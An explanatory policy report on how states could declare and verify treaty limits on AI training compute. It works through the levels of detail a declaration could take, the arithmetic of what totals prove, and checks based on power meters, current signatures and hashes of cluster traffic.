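# National Compute Totals or Customer Records: What States Should Declare to Verify Limits on AI Training

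## What would a state declare under a treaty that limits AI training?

A treaty that limits AI training would cap the computing that states, or the companies inside them, may use to build AI models. Each member state would report how much it had used, and the other members would need a way to check the report. No such treaty is in force as of December 2026, but researchers have published draft agreements and a fair amount of work on verification. Anyone turning a draft into a treaty has to decide how much detail a state must declare, which could range from a single figure for the whole country to a record of every large job and the customer who ordered it.

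### Training and how to measure it

Developers train an AI model by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its outputs on a very large body of examples. A training run is one continuous or linked computation that produces or updates a model. The definition includes linked computations because a developer can stop a run, save the model and resume a month later in another building.

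The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Large runs take so many that people quote them in powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24. (FLOP/s, with the added "s", is a speed: operations per second.) An outsider would normally estimate the FLOP of a run from its chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. The estimate also needs the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak which the workload achieves:

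FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip in this literature, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Ten thousand of them would need three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, a month to reach 10^25 and nearly eight years to reach 10^27. The 40% is an assumption, and at 30% the same chip-hours would yield a quarter less computation.

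The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, says that one main reason to limit computing, rather than data or research, is that advanced AI requires it. The brief adds that governments could control where the hardware goes or change its design. Chip production also depends on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

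The same paper acknowledges a lasting weakness in this approach. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a dangerous capability, so a limit has to fall over time to keep covering the same danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that proving a model was trained with fewer than some number of operations does not show that the number was the right limit. It supports verification because a state may refuse to restrain itself if it cannot trust that its rivals are doing the same.

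### The diplomatic position in December 2026

Governments have moved towards common rules this year, but not towards a numerical limit on training. GDN Online reported that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, was a forum for discussing rules, not for negotiating a treaty. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued on 21 September, seeks mandatory testing and raises the possibility of an international oversight body. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

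Nine governments and nine companies signed a further declaration in Paris on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, lists verification among the areas that urgently need results but sets no limit on computing power. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

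Neither the United States nor China signed in Paris. The two agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, at a summit that produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement covers how much AI training either country may do. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that same week in November that his country would not allow international rules that stifle the technology.

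Limits on AI have support inside the industry. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, an opinion piece of 2 December, Fauchet (2026) recounts a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers agree on common limits to what their models can do. Those limits would apply to capability rather than computing. Fauchet wants a global agreement and lists unsettled questions, including how to measure the limits and who monitors them.

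### Who holds the information

Every declaration involves a prover, the state showing that it complies, and a verifier, the state or international body that checks. Under a treaty between rivals, each state would be both prover and verifier.

The prover starts with little of the information. A company that trains models on its own cluster has the most, since it knows the chips, the hours, the operations, the data and the finished model. A cloud provider, which rents out chips, knows who paid and how many chips ran for how long. It may not know what the customer ran on them, in which case it can only estimate the FLOP. A government knows what these firms must report by law, plus what it learns from trade records, building permits and its own intelligence services. A national declaration would therefore compile company reports, and either a company or the ministry could introduce a false figure.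 Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, so their fairly hopeful verdict on monitoring known facilities does not cover that step.

### Three kinds of cap

What a state must declare depends first on the treaty's rule. The rest of this report uses an invented state, Ruritania, as its example. Ruritania has 10,000 H100-class chips in three data centres, at Strelsau, Zenda and Hentzau, and its companies carried out seven large training runs last year.

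A cap on chips limits how many a state may own. Ruritania would count its chips when it joined and report additions and losses afterwards, and nobody would need to know what the chips were used for. A national cap limits the total FLOP that all large training in the state may use in a period. If the cap is 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year, Ruritania complies, because its seven runs used 4.8 × 10^25. A per-run cap limits each training run separately. If that cap is 10^25 FLOP, Ruritania has to show that its largest run stayed below it. The national total can't show this, because two runs of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, both over the cap, would give the same total.

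The published proposals mostly concern the last of these. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four of them, all from 2025, set numerical thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The other four cover verification methods and don't specify a threshold.

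| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored from | Speed banned above | Speed licensed or monitored from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP (monitored) | not set | 16 H100 chips (monitored) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | not set | not set | not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s (licensed) |
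| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s (licensed) |

Post-training is further training of a model after its main training run. Miotti and colleagues would also require a license for post-training, but the requirement would apply to any change that makes the model more capable, regardless of how many FLOP it uses.

The thresholds for outright bans differ by up to a factor of a thousand. With all its chips on one job, Ruritania would cross the lowest in three days and the highest in about eight years. The speed limits work more like a cap on chips, because 10,000 H100s deliver 10^19 FLOP/s at their peak. Two of the eight proposals, Al Ramiah et al. and Scher et al., would also cap chip production. None of the figures in the comparison is a national cap. Like the four drafts, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of recent treaty proposals,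 recommends a treaty with a compute threshold for development.

A lower threshold also means that a state must report more runs. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for what they call large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips for multiple months. Two thousand H100s running for two months do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, about 400 times less, which sixteen H100s can reach in under three weeks. A declaration system that works for seven runs a year may not work for the number of runs that such a low threshold would cover.

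### The ladder of detail

Ruritania could meet its duty to declare at any of five levels. Each level after the first includes everything in the one before it and adds more. In this example, a "large" training run is one that uses more than 10^24 FLOP.

| Rung | What Ruritania declares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National total | One figure for all large training in the year | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
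| 2. Totals per facility | One figure for each data centre | Strelsau 3.0 × 10^25; Zenda 1.5 × 10^25; Hentzau 0.3 × 10^25 |
| 3. Runs without names | A run record for each run: time, place, chips, chip-hours, estimated FLOP | Strelsau, 3 March to 18 April, 5,000 H100s, 5.6 million chip-hours, 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 4. Runs with stable pseudonyms | The same, with a code that stays with each customer | The same entry, customer K-17 |
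| 5. Named customers | The same, with the customer's identity | The same entry, Elphberg Labs |

The first two rungs are aggregate declarations, which give totals for a state or a facility without identifying customers or runs. The fifth is a full customer-level record, which ties a run record to the identity of whoever ordered the computing. Anyone with the fifth-rung records can add them up to get the first-rung totals, but the totals aren't enough to reconstruct the records.

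The fourth rung adds a customer pseudonym to the third rung's list of runs. Suppose customer K-17 appears again in June, at Zenda, with a run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Both of K-17's runs are below the per-run cap, but if the second continued the first, they are one linked run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and Ruritania is in breach. A verifier with only the third rung's list would have no sign that the two jobs, in different cities, were connected. With the pseudonym, it would know that they came from the same customer and could ask whether the second continued the first.

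The ladder describes what a state records and could hand over. Who sees the records and what the state proves from them are separate choices. Ruritania's ministry might keep named records for every run, give the foreign verifier only the national total, and support that total with a proof based on the hidden records. Baker and colleagues have a similar arrangement in mind when they define "declared" as self-reported, preferably by technical means that keep the contents confidential.

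### Ownership, use and what goes missing

A declaration of ownership lists which chips exist, where they are and who owns them. A declaration of use describes how those chips were used over a given period. A declaration of ownership is enough for a cap on chips, but the other two caps need a declaration of use. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reporting of compute use.

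The two kinds of declaration can also link the same training run to different states. If Elphberg Labs rents chips in a neighbouring country, the neighbour declares the hardware, and the drafters have to decide whether the neighbour or Elphberg's home state counts the training towards its national cap. Without a rule, both states might report the run, or neither might.

At every rung, a verifier wants assurance that the declaration is accurate and complete. It is accurate if what the state declared is true, for example that the Strelsau run took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and not twice that. It is complete if the state left out nothing it should have declared, such as an eighth run or a fourth data centre. Baker and colleagues divide verification in the same way, and they split completeness into two tasks. The first is to account for all the use of the data centres the verifier knows about, which it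 can attempt by compute accounting (checking that declared uses add up to what the known chips could have done). The second is to establish that there are no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips that could do the same job.

A more detailed declaration gives the verifier more to check for accuracy, but it helps much less with checking completeness, because a state can submit accurate, named records of seven training runs and omit an eighth.

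Public evidence on chips indicates the size of the second problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which show that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Epoch AI had found the facilities housing only 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites, and a wider search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that most of the untraced chips could be traced too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. A million chips as fast as the H100, gathered in one place, would pass 10^27 FLOP, the highest threshold for a ban in the table, in about a month.

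## What can a national total prove?

Suppose that every figure Ruritania declares is true and that it has left nothing out. Its national total of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP would then be enough to show that it obeyed some rules, but for others it would leave the question open. (How other states could check the total against chips and electricity is a separate problem.)

### Matching the declaration to the cap

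A list of chips is enough for a cap on chips. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier can then focus on finding large clusters missing from the list. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose limits on speed, which need a similar list broken down by cluster.

A national cap on training needs only the national total, however the state's companies divided the work among runs.

Other rules concern what the computing was for. Baker and colleagues argue that, to verify that a state refrained from certain kinds of AI development, it can be enough to verify how much computing went to development and how much to everything else, and then examine only the development part. Cloud providers could establish the split by classifying their customers' workloads, or the state could lock some chips into fixed groups that are impractical for training. For these rules, the split only reduces how much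 computing the verifier has to examine.

If the rule limits the share of computing used for research, though, a verified split is enough. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies shift computing away from research that makes AI more capable, and they estimate the effect of capping that research at 15% of a company's computing. In their example of a company with no cap, this research takes 64% of the computing and serving customers takes 19%. But a company that doubled its chips could double its research computing and stay within the cap, so a treaty meant to limit the amount would also need the total.

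A per-run cap, the usual kind in the published drafts, is harder to check against a national total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) argues that numerical caps prevent disputes over what qualitative language means, but such a cap still requires states to declare the quantity it limits.

| Rule | Declaration that is enough, if true and complete |
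|---|---|
| Cap on chips | Chips owned |
| Cap on the speed of a cluster | Chips in each cluster |
| National cap on training | National total |
| Cap on the share used for development | Split between development and other uses |
| Per-run cap | National total, if it is no higher than the cap; otherwise usually the largest run as well |

### What the total implies about the largest run

Let T be the total FLOP of all the runs a state must report, N the number of those runs, and m the reporting floor, meaning the size at which a run becomes reportable. The largest run must be at least as big as the average, which is T/N. It also has an upper limit, because each of the other N − 1 runs used at least m, and the largest can have used only what they left over. So:

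T/N ≤ largest run ≤ T − (N − 1)m

The largest run can be at either end of the range. It equals T/N when all the runs are the same size, and it reaches the upper limit when all the others are exactly at the floor. Narrowing the range further requires more information.

Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10^26 FLOP and requires states to report runs of at least 10^25. A state accurately declares ten runs totaling 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the runs were equal, each used 3 × 10^25, less than a third of the cap. If nine used 10^25 each, the tenth used 2.1 × 10^26, more than twice the cap. The verifier can't tell from the number of runs, the total and the reporting floor whether the state broke the cap.

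By the same inequality, if C is the cap, the state has certainly complied when T is no more than C + (N − 1)m, and has certainly broken the rule when T is more than N × C. For ten runs, these limits are 1.9 × 10^26 and 10^27. A declared total between them, a range spanning a factor of about five, doesn't prove whether the state kept to the cap.

If the state doesn't give the number of runs, the verifier can only compare the total with the cap of 10^26. A total below the cap proves compliance, because no single run can be larger than the total. A higher total doesn't show whether the state complied, because the state could have divided the work among many small runs.

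With the total still at 3 × 10^26, a count of one or two runs would prove a breach, three to twenty would prove neither breach nor compliance, and twenty-one or more would prove compliance. A state therefore has a reason to report as many runs as it can, and it could raise the count by entering a single run as several, each above the floor. So the treaty's definition of a run matters even when a state declares only a total and a count.

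The count hardly helps when a state has many runs. With a hundred runs and the same floor and cap, the total proves compliance only if it is at most 1.09 × 10^27 FLOP, so the average run must be within 9% of the floor. Run counts this high are plausible. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models (large general-purpose models) will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and any country that trained a large share of them would have this problem.

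Ruritania's figures are smaller but lead to the same difficulty. With seven runs, a floor of 10^24 and a total of 4.8 × 10^25, its largest run could be anywhere from 6.9 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^25, which could be below or above a 10^25 cap. Totals per facility help a little. Hentzau's total is 3 × 10^24, so no run there can have exceeded the cap. If Strelsau had four of the runs and Zenda two, the largest could have been 2.7 × 10^25 at Strelsau or 1.4 × 10^25 at Zenda, so a run at either site could have exceeded the cap.

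Even the conclusion about Hentzau assumes that each run stayed in one building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and that a ban on large runs would give violators a reason to spread them out. Each site's total would then include only its part of the run.

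The total must also cover the same runs as the count. Suppose that 5 × 10^25 of the 3 × 10^26 in the ten-run example came from jobs below the floor. The ten large runs would then average 2.5 × 10^25, and the lower bound of 3 × 10^25 would be wrong. The upper bound would still hold, since the small jobs leave less compute for the largest run.

### Adding the largest run, or counts by size

In the ten-run example, the verifier needs only one more number, the size of the largest run. If the state truthfully declares that this run used 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, it has complied with the 10^26 cap. The verifier learns nothing about the other nine runs except that together they used the remaining 2.15 × 10^26 FLOP.

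A state that would rather not give the exact size of its largest run could declare how many runs fall into each of several size bands:

| Size of run | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 10^25 up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 |
| 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 3 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 |

The zero in the last row shows that the state complied. The other rows allow a rough check on the total. Ten runs distributed this way must have used between 1.6 × 10^26 and 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so a declared total of 6 × 10^26 would contradict the table.

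Bands work best when one of their edges matches the cap. If the parties later wanted to lower the cap to 5 × 10^25, they could infer from a declared maximum of 8.5 × 10^25 that at least one of last year's runs would have been illegal. The table alone would not show whether any of the three runs in the middle band exceeded the new cap. Narrower bands would help, but they would also reveal more. Epoch AI already keeps counts of this kind outside any treaty, tracking models that exceed 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

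If a treaty has more than one cap, states need to declare their largest run under each. Under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be legal as ordinary training but five times the limit as post-training. If a state declared only that figure as its maximum for both types, inspectors could not tell whether it had complied.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, recently wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This is a loose declaration by size band. It would not show compliance with a cap of 10^26 FLOP per training run because, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, it is consistent with some of the company's leading models having used more. To show compliance, Anthropic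 would have to declare how many models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and that number would have to be zero.

### Why a maximum is hard to check

A ministry that declares its largest run in one line is making a claim about every run in the country. Suppose the state in the ten-run example had one run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but declares a maximum of 8.5 × 10^25 and assigns the other 6.5 × 10^25 to its smaller runs on paper. The declared total of 3 × 10^26 is still true. Measurements of chips and power could confirm it exactly without revealing the breach, because they would test only the sum, and the state lied about how that sum was divided among runs.

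The declared maximum must fall within the range that the total and the count allow. This check would expose a maximum below the average, such as 2 × 10^25 when the average is 3 × 10^25, but the range is so wide that a state could easily declare a false maximum that passes.

To go further, an inspector would need a record of each run, showing which chips it used and for how long. The inspector could then compare the sum of the records with the total, confirm that no run exceeds the maximum, and test a sample of the records against other evidence. The inspector would also have to check whether a single run had been recorded as two. Checking a declaration by size band would require the same records, because putting a run in the wrong band also leaves the total unchanged.

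The public does not need to see those records. The full web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a published aggregate compiled from private records. A company would log every workload with its user, chip type and chip-hours, then classify the workloads and add them up. Every two weeks, it might publish only the resulting percentages, an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of projects. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's job into checking that the visible computing follows the claimed split and checking that there is no hidden use.

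Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With further measures, they think the error could be held to about 6%, though no one has tried this on a country. An error of 6% on a total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 1.8 × 10^25, which is enough to hide a reportable run but far too little to hide a run above the 10^26 cap. On a total of 2 × 10^27, the same error would be 1.2 × 10^26, which is enough to hide a run above the cap.

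Small omissions of different kinds can also add up. A state might understate its compute use at known data centres and do a little more training at a hidden one, with each part too small to count as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, for example setting each check's threshold at half the size of the violation the verifier wants to rule out.

### Where totals are enough, and where they fall short

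Totals are useful for more than checking a national cap. Regular figures show trends, and it is important for a government to know that a rival's training has doubled in a year, even if it can't identify a single run. Anthropic has begun to publish figures of this sort about itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week is too short to show a trend, but later snapshots by the same method would.

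Totals also let states compare themselves with each other. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI computing at about nine to one and argues that this gives the United States room to slow down. A treaty would give both governments declared figures to debate instead of outside estimates. The choice of what to declare would matter, however, because a state with nine times another's computing power can still devote a smaller share of it to training.

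Third, declared totals can serve as a public baseline. In his post on X, McCandlish also wrote that people often overestimate the computing needed to train Anthropic's models. Anyone who based a cap on such estimates might have set it well above what the leading models need. Declared totals would limit how large all the estimates together could be, though they would not correct the estimate for any particular model.

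A national total is of little use for answering questions about particular developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Since other users account for so much of the computing, a rise in a national total could come from one leading company or from dozens of smaller ones.

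A national total also doesn't show whether several runs built one model. Ruritania's 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP could have trained seven separate models or one model in seven stages. If it was one model, the stages count as a single linked run, which used nearly five times as much compute as a cap of 10^25 FLOP allows.

A total doesn't show what the runs were for, either. The same number of operations could go into a weather model or a system for finding flaws in other countries' software. Scher and Thiergart use training thresholds in their analysis partly because the size of a run is sometimes, but not always, a proxy for its risk. A national total for large training also leaves out the small experiments that developers use to improve their algorithms, so the declared total could stay flat while those improvements accumulate. Lifland argues that if states delay large runs but let this research continue,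 the accumulated improvements will produce a sudden jump when the next large run goes ahead.

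## How can a declared total be checked against chips and power?

Ruritania's declared total is of little use unless other governments can check it. Outsiders can roughly measure how much computing a state did because chips occupy buildings and draw electricity while they work. Compute accounting compares that measurement with the declaration. Baker and colleagues reason that if the declared uses account for nearly all the computing that the known chips did, the state can't also have used those chips for a large undeclared run.

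### From a count of chips to a remainder

Inspectors would begin by counting the chips. Ruritania's 10,000 chips could run for at most 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so its companies could not have used more than that in the known data centres.

The inspectors would then need to know how many of those hours the chips were active. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that feed power to each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras to catch interference. They expect many methods of counting chip-hours to work, because the chip-hour is a coarse unit, a running chip has several measurable physical effects, and the industry already bills by it. Suppose the meters record 80 million active chip-hours.

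At 40% utilisation, those hours come to 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP. Subtracting the declared 4.8 × 10^25 leaves 6.7 × 10^25, enough for six runs at a 10^25 cap. But Ruritania has hidden nothing, because its chips spent the rest of their time on inference (running finished models for users), small experiments and ordinary scientific work, none of which belongs in a total for large training.

A verifier therefore can't check a national training total unless the state also declares, at least in broad categories, what else it used its chips for. If Ruritania declares another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP for other uses, the unexplained remainder shrinks to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 4.5% of the year's computing and half of what a run at the cap would use. The remainder might come from a faulty meter, a wrong estimate of utilisation or an undeclared eighth run, and the inspectors would have to find out which site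 and which weeks it came from.

Some of the other uses are hard to confirm. For scientific work on AI chips, Baker and colleagues say the state could show non-sensitive jobs openly, let the verifier classify jobs from their code or data flows, or move the work to other types of chip. Dean and Larsen, whose accounts cover single companies, add an entry for idle computing, which includes spare machines, downtime and racks not yet in use. It accounts for 7% in their example. They also convert different chip models into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, and any error in the conversion rate carries over into the total.

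### Three ways to estimate what the chips did

Estimating utilisation is the hardest step. Baker and colleagues say it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the code, and that no simple measurement reveals it. They describe three ways around this problem.

**Assume efficient use.** The verifier takes the declared FLOP and works out how many chip-hours an efficient operator would have needed. Only those hours count as explained:

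chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)

Ruritania declared 5.6 million chip-hours for the Strelsau run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation, the formula accounts for all of them. But if the engineers actually reached 50%, the run needed only 4.4 million, and the chips could have done 2 × 10^24 FLOP of secret training in the other 1.1 million. If the verifier assumes 50% and the engineers reached only 40%, Ruritania has 1.1 million chip-hours that it can't explain, even though it was honest. A high assumption therefore catches more cheating but puts honest states under suspicion. Baker and colleagues would set it at the best level achievable in practice and help states to reach it. They note that about 50% is already common in training.

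The formula also needs the chip's true peak speed. A manufacturer might understate it to help its own government, so the verifier could compare the chip with known ones or strip it down and scan its layers.

**A verifier can infer the number of operations from power use** by multiplying the energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. That ratio changes with the type of arithmetic, the traffic to and from memory, the clock speed and the cooling. The weather can also matter. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day while it trained Llama 3. The same power reading can also correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chip was training a model or serving users, so the state would have to show results that match one use or the other.

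Repeated calculations cause a further error. Training programs often calculate an intermediate result twice, because that can be faster than fetching it from memory. The meter counts both calculations, but the declaration counts only one. If Ruritania says its chips did a third more operations than the 8 × 10^24 it declared for Strelsau, the verifier has to decide whether the extra 2.7 × 10^24 came from repetition or another run. A treaty could limit how much repetition a state may claim. Banning repetition would remove the doubt but make training considerably less efficient.

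A declared workload should produce a recognizable pattern of power use or data flow, so the verifier can also count the chip-hours that show this physical signature instead of estimating FLOP from the meters. The verifier could learn the pattern by running the same workload on similar hardware that it trusts, or the state could derive the pattern from a model of the workload. This check could fail if someone found a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while producing the same pattern, because the remaining hours would be free for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues leave open whether that is possible.

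Signatures can support the efficiency assumption, since a new technique that raises utilisation above the expected level may also change the signature. For all three methods, meters closer to the chips reduce the error but cost more. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but the verifier must then estimate and subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip could mean redesigning the servers and installing thousands of sensors. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. To protect the state's secrets, they could read the meters on site under supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with their own devices.

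### How much a small error can hide

For a state with a million chips, even a good estimate leaves a lot of computing in doubt. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) the chips would do:

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP

An error of 5% in one quarter's total is about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a whole run at a 10^26 cap, so the verifier couldn't rule out a breach even if the accounts balanced to within 5%. To exclude a single hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the verifier would need an error below about 3.2% for one quarter, or 0.8% for a full year. Assuming 40% utilisation when the real figure is 42% is enough to cause a 5% error. Dean and Larsen hope to reach a similar error, 6%.

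Separate accounts for each cluster make it harder to hide a large training run within the margin of error. Suppose the state divides its million chips into twenty clusters of 50,000 and the verifier checks each one separately. A cluster does 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a 5% margin of error is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the cap. To hide a run of 10^26 FLOP within the quarter, the state would have to use the full margin in thirteen clusters at once and link the pieces into one run. This is a strong reason to require at least the second rung of the ladder, totals per facility.

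The small errors still add up. A verifier that assumes the wrong utilisation will probably make the same mistake everywhere, and a state that wants to cheat would use the margin in its own favour at every site. In either case, the total error stays at 5%. If the errors were random and independent, overestimates at some clusters would offset underestimates at others, and the total error would be only about 1.1%.

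Even a small margin of unexplained computing can also add up to a large training run over time. A margin of 5% in one cluster of 50,000 chips amounts to 10^18 FLOP/s, which would take more than three years to produce a run of 10^26 FLOP but only about four months to produce one of 10^25. A verifier who checks each quarter separately would miss such a slow run, and so should carry unexplained computing forward from one quarter to the next.

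### Measuring the current into a chip

Researchers have started to test physical signatures on real hardware. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip that includes the H100, as it alternated between being idle and doing training or inference. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits round a wire and measures the current from outside.

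Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of permitted work, here idling and inference. It then divided new recordings into short windows and flagged those that looked different from permitted work. This approach needs no examples of forbidden work, which is useful because a verifier can't collect samples of every disguise in advance. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in one test, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

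One false alarm is too few to establish a rate. If the rate it implies did hold and every chip in Ruritania had its own monitor, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and react only when many monitors in a cluster raised alarms together, since a large run occupies thousands of chips at once. Someone would have to test this on a cluster to find out how well it works.

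The experiment also used a rule that is easier to enforce than most treaties' rules would be. It forbade all training, so the detector only had to separate training from everything else. A national or per-run cap allows some training, so a verifier would also need to tell declared runs from undeclared ones and know the size of each. The method therefore suits chips that a state has set aside for inference, where any training would be a violation.

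The result depends above all on an honest reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, so an operator would notice that mistake at once. It is more dangerous if the operator trains a model while making the recording, because the monitor can then miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording or make it themselves on hardware they trust.

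### Recording a cluster's outside traffic

Data going in and out of a cluster offer a separate check on what its chips were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. The device would calculate a hash of the traffic, a short value that is always the same for the same data and changes if the data are altered. The verifier would receive and timestamp only the hashes, while the state kept the data.

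Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random. For each one, the state would send the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which would rerun the workload and check that it produced the same hash. A state that had lied about the workload couldn't alter the record afterward. If enough samples matched, the verifier could conclude that the declared work had left the chips little time for anything else, which is also what compute accounting is meant to show.

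The number of records a verifier needs to check depends on the share of false records it wants to detect, not on the total volume of traffic. If a fraction p of the records is false, checking k records at random will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, a verifier would have a 96% chance of catching a state that had misreported one record in a thousand.

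Each side could monitor the other's equipment through passive splitters, which copy the light in an optical fibre, so the two governments wouldn't have to agree on a processor that both trust. Cankaya and colleagues also estimated the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips serving chatbot users. In the least efficient case, the state would keep about 1,260 petabytes of data a year and the verifier 200 petabytes of hashes. The drives for the state's data would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

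Cankaya and colleagues have simulated this design in software but have not built it in hardware. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while the cluster in their example would send out about 8,000 times as much. They point to commercial network equipment that already performs the separate steps at high speed, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

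Even a finished device would only be meant to stop the results of a secret run from leaving the cluster unnoticed; it could not directly stop the run itself. Rerunning a model doesn't always reproduce its output exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and someone could hide data in them. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculate, for a cluster of 200,000 chips, someone could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. More exact reruns would leave less room to hide data. The scheme also relies on physical inspection to ensure that the monitored links are the only way out.

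Under a treaty that limits training, such records would be most useful alongside accounts for each cluster. A state that spread a run over thirteen clusters would normally have to move a lot of data between them, and the verifier could ask which declared job the traffic belonged to.

### Chips that nobody declared

Meters and network devices cover only the chips the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the cap falls.

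Their reasoning depends on what can be done when the other measures fail. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can have its power cut off. If they lose track of new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. The size of a forbidden training run makes little difference to either fallback. There is no such fallback for a hidden facility, and smaller facilities are harder to tell apart from other buildings.

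| Size of hidden cluster | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
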